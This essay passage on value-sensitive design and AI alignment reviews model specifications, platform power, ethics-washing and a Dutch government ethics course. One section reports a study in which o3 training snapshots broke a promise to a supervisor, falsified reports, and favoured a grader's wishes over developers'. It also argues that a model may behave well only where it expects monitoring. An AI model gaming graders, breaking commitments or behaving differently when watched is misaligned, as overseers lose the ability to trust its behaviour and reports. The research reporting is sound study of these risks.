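Developers have since filled in much of the middle. *Claude’s Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Model Spec covers topics such as honesty and conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update of 18 August that clarifies, among other things, how a model should handle false premises in a question.

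Each company's document closely resembles a value hierarchy, though neither company presents it as one. Honesty is a value, and "don't go along with a false premise" is a norm that applies honesty to conversation. A test made of questions with false premises could serve as the requirement. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a suite of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's document. The regular updates to the documents also fit van de Poel's advice that designers should expect values to change.

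The similarity ends when engineers implement the requirements. If a tax department bans postal codes as an input, its engineers delete the column and the network never receives it. A developer who writes "be honest" has to train the model to be honest, and the model may instead learn something else that scores equally well in training. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a "north star", meaning a guide. AI alignment therefore adds a step below the lowest level of van de Poel's diagram, from the requirement to what the model has learned, and nobody can check that step by reading the document that states the requirement.

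### Learning to please the grader

An experiment by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research shows how much the two can differ. Much of today's training consists of tasks that an automated grader scores. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

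Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run without safety training. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained both on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers used training rather than putting these claims in the instructions because a capable model might recognise a test and choose the answer that testers like to see.

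Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that they needed to finish a programming task. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The early snapshot broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

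To test whether the model had simply become more sensitive to what anyone wants, the researchers set different parties against each other over harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other parties.

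Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on invented documents may have altered the models in ways the researchers didn't detect. Because the snapshots had no safety training, the 87% figure is not an estimate of how often a released model would break a promise. The trend matters more than that figure because it suggests that training for capability can by itself teach a model to please its grader.

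Højmark and colleagues don't discuss the experiment's consequences for design for values. The hospital's table met a badly chosen requirement, and a better one would have helped. But a reward-seeking model may meet even a well-chosen requirement only while it believes that somebody is grading it, and better concepts and norms would not fix that.

It also undermines Van de Poel's suggested way to check a design, which is to use a prototype as intended and see whether it realises the value. The late snapshot kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so it would have done well on a test that it believed was checking for honesty. Monitoring in use may have the same problem, since a model can treat a monitor as another grader and behave well only where it expects to be monitored. Such a model would also fail the tracking condition for meaningful human control,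 because it responds to the grader's preferences rather than its developers' reasons when the two conflict.

### What each field lacks

Alignment researchers can offer Delft researchers part of the validation method that van de Poel found missing. They can change a system's beliefs and observe how it behaves, which tells them something about why it behaves well that they couldn't learn from a requirement or an ordinary test. The method is still delicate. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that when a model shows no effect, it may be free of the problem or may just have been given the wrong documents.

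Their experiment doesn't measure whether the developers' wishes are good. It counts a model as well behaved if it follows the wishes of either users or OpenAI's leadership, and in most of the tests those wishes concerned coding style. Suppose a benefits agency orders its model to treat a missing signature as fraud, and the model complies whether or not anyone is watching. The model would pass the test even though families would lose their benefits. Design for values requires the agency to ask beforehand who will bear the consequences and whether it can justify the rule to them. Some alignment researchers do address such questions. Gabriel, for example, looks for principles that treat people fairly and can win wide support despite their disagreements, but a training method doesn't supply those principles.

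Delft's philosophers also design the procedures for using a model. An insurer in New Zealand immediately pays every claim that its AI system approves, which is almost 95% of all claims, and sends every possible rejection to a person, who reviews it in full and has to give reasons. This works because fraudulent claims are rare and the insurer can afford to pay a few by mistake. Nobody needs to know what the model has learned about honesty, because its errors cost the insurer money and don't deny a customer a valid claim.

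Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want AI safety as a whole to move towards designing institutions and procedures along with technology. They also want developers to stop relying on very large general-purpose models and to build smaller ones for limited purposes, because engineers can state what a limited system should and shouldn't do. The insurer could plan for its model's mistakes because there were only two kinds, paying a bad claim and flagging a good one. A general-purpose model that writes code, answers patients and handles claims can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list beforehand.

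## From 2021: power, ethics-washing and the method in practice

The developer of an iPhone app may know exactly how to protect users' privacy and still be unable to do it, because Apple decides what data the app can access, what it has to ask users and whether they can download it. The founders of value-sensitive design acknowledge this kind of difficulty. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021), including van den Hoven, set out eight "grand challenges" for the method. These came out of a 2016 workshop in Leiden and include accounting for power and evaluating the method itself.

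### Designers who don't decide

In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, Mattis Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021) define power as the ability to get a design decision made, even against resistance. They ask who has that ability when a product depends on somebody else's technology. (Mattis Jacobs, of Hamburg, is not the Naomi Jacobs who recommended mid-level theories.)

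On the iPhone, it is mostly Apple that decides what privacy requires. Some apps used to get round the phone's limits on location data by reading the hardware addresses of devices it had connected to and looking them up in public databases of device locations. Apple blocked this in 2017. The change protected users, but it also disabled apps that needed the addresses to offer network services. Their developers might have found a way to protect privacy and keep the apps working, but Apple had already settled the matter.

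Jacobs and colleagues call a meaningful use of VSD "virtually non-viable" for developers in this position. That seems too strong, since they also acknowledge that a developer can always collect less data than the platform allows. Apple's power also served privacy in this case, and if a platform company used VSD to design its own interfaces, it would affect every app on the platform. App developers still lack the power to interpret a value differently from Apple, or to protect a value when Apple's rules get in the way.

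Power is a problem even in systems that no company owns. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many independent computers maintain together. After an attacker stole assets worth about $55 million, Ethereum's core developers wrote an update that reversed the theft. They put the community's trust above the principle that nobody can alter the record. But they could only propose the update. Most miners, who run the computers that validate transactions, adopted it, while a minority refused and kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic. Jacobs and colleagues think VSD could help in such systems by representing the various groups and balancing their interests, as long as someone also considers the people who have no say.

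App developers have fewer options. They can choose another platform, if there is one, or join a public campaign. Jacobs and colleagues want competition authorities and lawmakers to do much of the rest, and point to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, then still a proposal. This division of labour is sensible, but it means some designers need a political victory before they can use the method properly.

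Other approaches to ethical design also neglect power. In *Ethics and Values in Design*, Donia and Shaw sorted 18 approaches, and 13 critiques of them, by how much freedom each assumes designers have. A "high" view of designers' agency treats design as a mainly technical task that designers lead. A "moderate" view treats it as a political contest between groups, and a "low" view holds that culture and other large forces determine much of it. None of the approaches took the low view, and only one of the critiques did. Donia and Shaw rated VSD high because it presupposes that designers can identify the relevant values, prioritize the most affected indirect stakeholders, and build the result. They expect designers who overestimate their control to overlook the possibility of changing the corporate setting.

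That rating applies to Friedman's method. The Delft version is less open to the criticism in theory, because van den Hoven's idea of design had included incentives and institutions since 2007. But a broader definition of design doesn't give a designer authority over an institution, and it would not have saved the ethics work in either project that Manders-Huits and Zimmer described.

### Criticism from inside Delft

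Many technologies have no clear start, and people with little influence often first encounter a technology when it is already in use. In *From design intentions to critical practice*, published on the Delft Design for Values Institute's own website, Pozzi and Tacq (2024) argue that VSD serves these people badly because it expects designers to choose their values at the start of a project.

Giorgia Pozzi, then a doctoral candidate at Delft, and Alie Tacq give the example of software that scores how likely a patient is to misuse opioids. It grew out of simpler systems for keeping patients' records, so no one had the chance to design its values from scratch. The score may draw on a criminal record or a history of sexual assault as well as on medical history. If a patient who takes few drugs gets a high score, and her doctor trusts it over her account, she suffers what the philosopher Miranda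 Fricker calls epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things.

In 2020 van de Poel and others gave the company that runs a digital platform the task of monitoring it in use. Pozzi and Tacq reply that this is little help when the company doesn't do it. They want methods that outsiders such as patient activists could use. Their model is Turkopticon, a tool for people who do small paid tasks on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. It adds workers' reviews to the site's interface, so that other workers can decide whether a task is worth taking, and it helps workers contact one another.

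Turkopticon shows that outsiders can improve a system they don't own, though only within limits. A review may help a worker avoid a bad task, but it can't entitle her to a minimum wage. Patients would probably find it even harder to attach something similar to a hospital's software.

In Pozzi and De Proost's *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* (2024), the people without influence are Syrian refugees in Lebanon.

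In 2016, a Silicon Valley start-up launched a chatbot called Karim for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. It had tested Karim on only 60 people, mostly men and boys, although more than a million Syrian refugees lived there. In the United States, a sister product supplemented human therapy, but the refugees used Karim without supervision by a trained professional.

Pozzi and De Proost argue that Karim risks "participatory injustice", an idea from the philosopher Christopher Hookway. In his example, a teacher answers a student's requests for information but ignores a question meant as a contribution to the discussion. The teacher shuts the student out of the inquiry without disbelieving them. Therapy is also an inquiry, in which patients question their own beliefs and try out new ones. A chatbot that mainly gives out information, and follows Western ideas of how therapy should work, leaves them little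 room for this. Pozzi and De Proost hold that widening access to care doesn't justify this harm.

Part of the complaint has dated, because today's language models can converse much more freely than a chatbot from 2016, but the question of who decides what counts as help remains. The Karim project hired Syrians to adapt its language to their dialect, which is very different from having them decide what the chatbot is for. A design team could likewise interview every stakeholder and leave them all out of the decisions. Pozzi and De Proost are criticising chatbots here rather than VSD, and the first remedy they suggest is Capability Sensitive Design, a relative of VSD, with participation in inquiry as one of the capabilities to protect.

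### The charge of ethics-washing

Even if designers lack power, those who have it may find the designers' work useful. Drawing on earlier critics such as Wagner (2018), van Maanen (2022) argues in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that companies publish ethics guidelines to dispel concerns about their conduct. Companies can also go "ethics shopping", picking whichever principles restrict them least.

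Van Maanen thinks academic ethicists make ethics-washing easy by producing so many lists of abstract principles. He cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on how software engineers behaved. He also describes the experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin on an American commission on research with human subjects, whose members had very different beliefs but usually agreed about particular cases and disagreed only when they turned to principles. Van Maanen wants ethicists to begin with political questions, such as who is doing what to whom, and for whose benefit. For instance, persuading Amazon to make its smart speakers less harmful to the environment may achieve little if a competitor takes its place.

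Hollanek (2024), in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, makes a related complaint about toolkits, the cards, checklists and guidelines that are supposed to help engineers put ethics into practice. He argues that most of them treat ethics too narrowly to challenge the status quo. He doesn't want to abandon toolkits, and he finds better ones among those that draw on feminist theory and critical design. The makers of these toolkits refuse to separate ethics from politics.

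Others have defended ethics against its critics. Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, objects both to companies that use ethics as a façade and to scholars who therefore dismiss moral philosophy altogether. *Against the Conflation of Corporate Strategy, Ethics, and the Politics of AI* (2023), a reply to van Maanen, questions whether ethics is the problem.

There are three separate claims here: that companies misuse ethics, that value-sensitive design is easy to misuse, and that somebody has misused the Delft Centre in this way.

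Van Maanen objects that companies put more effort into writing guidelines than into enforcing them. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it doesn't make every guideline a sham. If a company publishes a concrete guideline, critics can at least hold the company to it.

He mentions VSD only in passing, so his argument doesn't settle whether the method is easy to misuse. There are other reasons to think it is, such as Manders-Huits's warning that designers may pick values to suit themselves. A bank that chose equal approval rates as its measure of fairness because they were cheap to achieve could truthfully say it had designed for fairness. Delft's demand for moral acceptability makes that choice harder to defend, but this matters only if someone asks the bank to justify it.

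A team can also follow every step of the method without asking whether anyone should use the system at all. Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, which discusses systems that government bodies use to combine their data, for example to detect fraud. They argue that VSD can reveal which public values are at stake but gives officials no standard for deciding whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. An agency that had already decided to use a system could therefore commission a careful study of values and proceed as planned.

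The Digital Ethics Centre's work with banks and government agencies gives them an opportunity to use its reputation to appear ethical, but doesn't show that they have done so. A critic would need a case in which, for example, an agency cited the Centre's advice while continuing to use a discriminatory risk model. Van Maanen and Hollanek write about AI ethics and its toolkits in general, and their arguments don't establish that this has happened with the Centre.

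Delft's philosophers answer the worry about misuse by arguing that a documented process makes design choices accountable. In *Digital ethics by design*, Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel (2025) argue that designers who work systematically from values to choices, and openly with the client, can later explain their choices. This matters most when designers and client continue to disagree.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because accountability takes more than an explanation. Van de Wal and colleagues use a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which someone explains and justifies their conduct to a forum and may face consequences. A value hierarchy can supply the explanation and some of the justification. A court, a parliament or a regulator has to act as the forum and impose any consequences, which it cannot do if the agency keeps the file to itself. An agency that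 released only the flattering pages would be using the documentation itself for ethics-washing.

### A course for government IT staff

Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues observe in a study of a European city's toolkit that little is known about how ethics toolkits and workshops affect the people who use them. The most direct evidence about design for values comes from a course that Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel taught at a Dutch government IT organisation, which advises public bodies and builds digital systems for them.

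They ran the course twice between March 2022 and March 2024, each time as six four-hour sessions over three months. The 12 participants they list include project managers, strategic advisers, IT architects, an interaction designer and a director. In each session the participants learned part of the method, heard about values such as fairness or transparency, and applied both to an imaginary AI system that either scheduled the charging of electric cars or told citizens which benefits they could claim. The exercises covered stakeholders, value hierarchies and the four strategies for value conflicts.

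The researchers brought participants back for a workshop, a year after the course for one group and several months after it for the other. They read out 13 statements, and participants held up a green card to agree, a red card to disagree, or both. Nobody could discuss the answers until everyone had given them. Each statement received nine answers, including these:

| Statement | Agree | Both | Disagree |
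|---|---|---|---|
| Through the course, I know more about the ethical side of data applications | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| I can raise ethical issues within my organisation | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| I can raise ethical issues with the client | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| I use aspects of the course in assignments | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| The course gave me practical tools for my daily tasks | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The course made me feel more responsible for ethical issues | 3 | 2 | 4 |
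| Since the course, I more often ask critical questions about values | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Since the course, I consult my team or client about values more often | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| I need more practical experience to apply the methods | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The participants felt able to talk about ethics, and they credited the course with giving them a shared language for it. But the two statements about raising issues measure only current ability, so they can't show whether participants had it before the course. No more than three of the nine agreed with any statement that the course had changed their sense of responsibility or their habits. Many said they already felt responsible and asked critical questions before the course. They noticed that their teams discussed ethics more, but they weren't sure whether this was due to the course or to the growing attention to ethics across government.

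Some participants did put the course to use by adding its methods to contracting documents, working on a "value compass" for the whole organisation and setting up a working group on AI.

Participants used the method mostly at the start of a project, in first meetings with a client, to bring out values and conflicts. They did not use it to derive technical requirements, the step that the value hierarchy is meant to support and that the Digital Ethics Centre calls crucial. Two participants said it was hard to tell when they had translated a value into a good enough norm.

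Early reflection can still matter more than a requirement. One participant had worked on a real app much like the imaginary one, which told citizens about subsidies and services. The team had thought about privacy, transparency and fairness, and had assumed that people missed out because they didn't know what they could claim. The participant came to see that some people may stay away because they distrust the government, in which case a better app might not help them. Van de Wal and colleagues find this kind of doubt missing from VSD, although here it did not come from the method's later steps and there is no sign that it changed the app.

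Clients were often an obstacle, because participants could discuss values only as far as the client was willing. Existing legal frameworks also tended to displace the discussion. One participant said that government quickly resorts to satisficing when values conflict: "Good is good enough, but who determines that?" Running out of time and money often decided it. Several participants thought the project owners and managers who make the decisions should have been taking the course.

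Sattlegger and colleagues identify a "technocratic bias" in their own approach. Design for values comes from engineering, and they write that it "remains silent on issues of power and procedural justice", including who should have a meaningful part in the design. Outside critics had made a similar criticism, but van de Poel, a leading developer of the method, is one of the three authors here. The course had the same limitation, because its participants considered citizens as stakeholders in an exercise, but everyone on the participant list was there as a professional.

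The study provides little evidence about how well the method works. The participants volunteered, though supervisors had encouraged some of them, so most cared about ethics from the start and had less room to improve. The authors designed, taught and evaluated the course, and they acknowledge that their choice of lectures may have influenced which values participants noticed. The study had no comparison group, and nobody measured whether any citizen got a fairer decision. Participants also judged the course in front of their teachers, which gave them some reason to be kind, so the seven red cards on consultation are more believable than the seven green ones on knowledge.

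### Redesigning the institution

By the end of the course, participants had moved from choosing data for an algorithm to asking how a government body should work. They argued that the organisation itself, including its processes and practices, should be designed. Delft has begun to teach this kind of design. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports in *Another successful edition of the Digital Ethics by Design Seminar Series* (2024) that Sattlegger co-hosted a seminar series in May 2024 for the Dutch government IT organisation ICTU, which covered how to design organisations for moral responsibility.

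Nouws (2026) takes the idea much further in his Delft dissertation, *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*. He starts from cases such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automatically detected supposed debts among welfare recipients. He uses "algorithmic Kafka" to describe the situation of citizens who are cornered by a digital bureaucracy and can't find out how to put things right. He argues that part of the cause is how public bodies organise design. When software replaces the judgement of front-line staff, its designers gain influence over individual decisions, yet many public servants who shape a system don't think of themselves as designers.

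Nouws therefore proposes to change the institutions in which design takes place, and he judges them by the standards of democracy and the rule of law. He sets out four principles. A public body should have a designer responsible for the whole system, and a specification that covers the organisation as well as the software. It should also build in reflection and learning, and subject the design process to checks and balances.

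Manders-Huits and Zimmer lacked checks and balances, since they had nobody to appeal to when others overruled them. A values advocate would be harder to ignore if they had a formal right to object and a body had to answer the objection.

Nouws also warns, in one of the propositions submitted with his dissertation, that calls for AI ethics give politicians opportunities to stifle political debate about AI systems. He expects his own proposals at best to make such Kafkaesque situations rarer. Public bodies would first have to adopt the proposals, so officials who can now overrule a designer would have to agree to give up some of that power.
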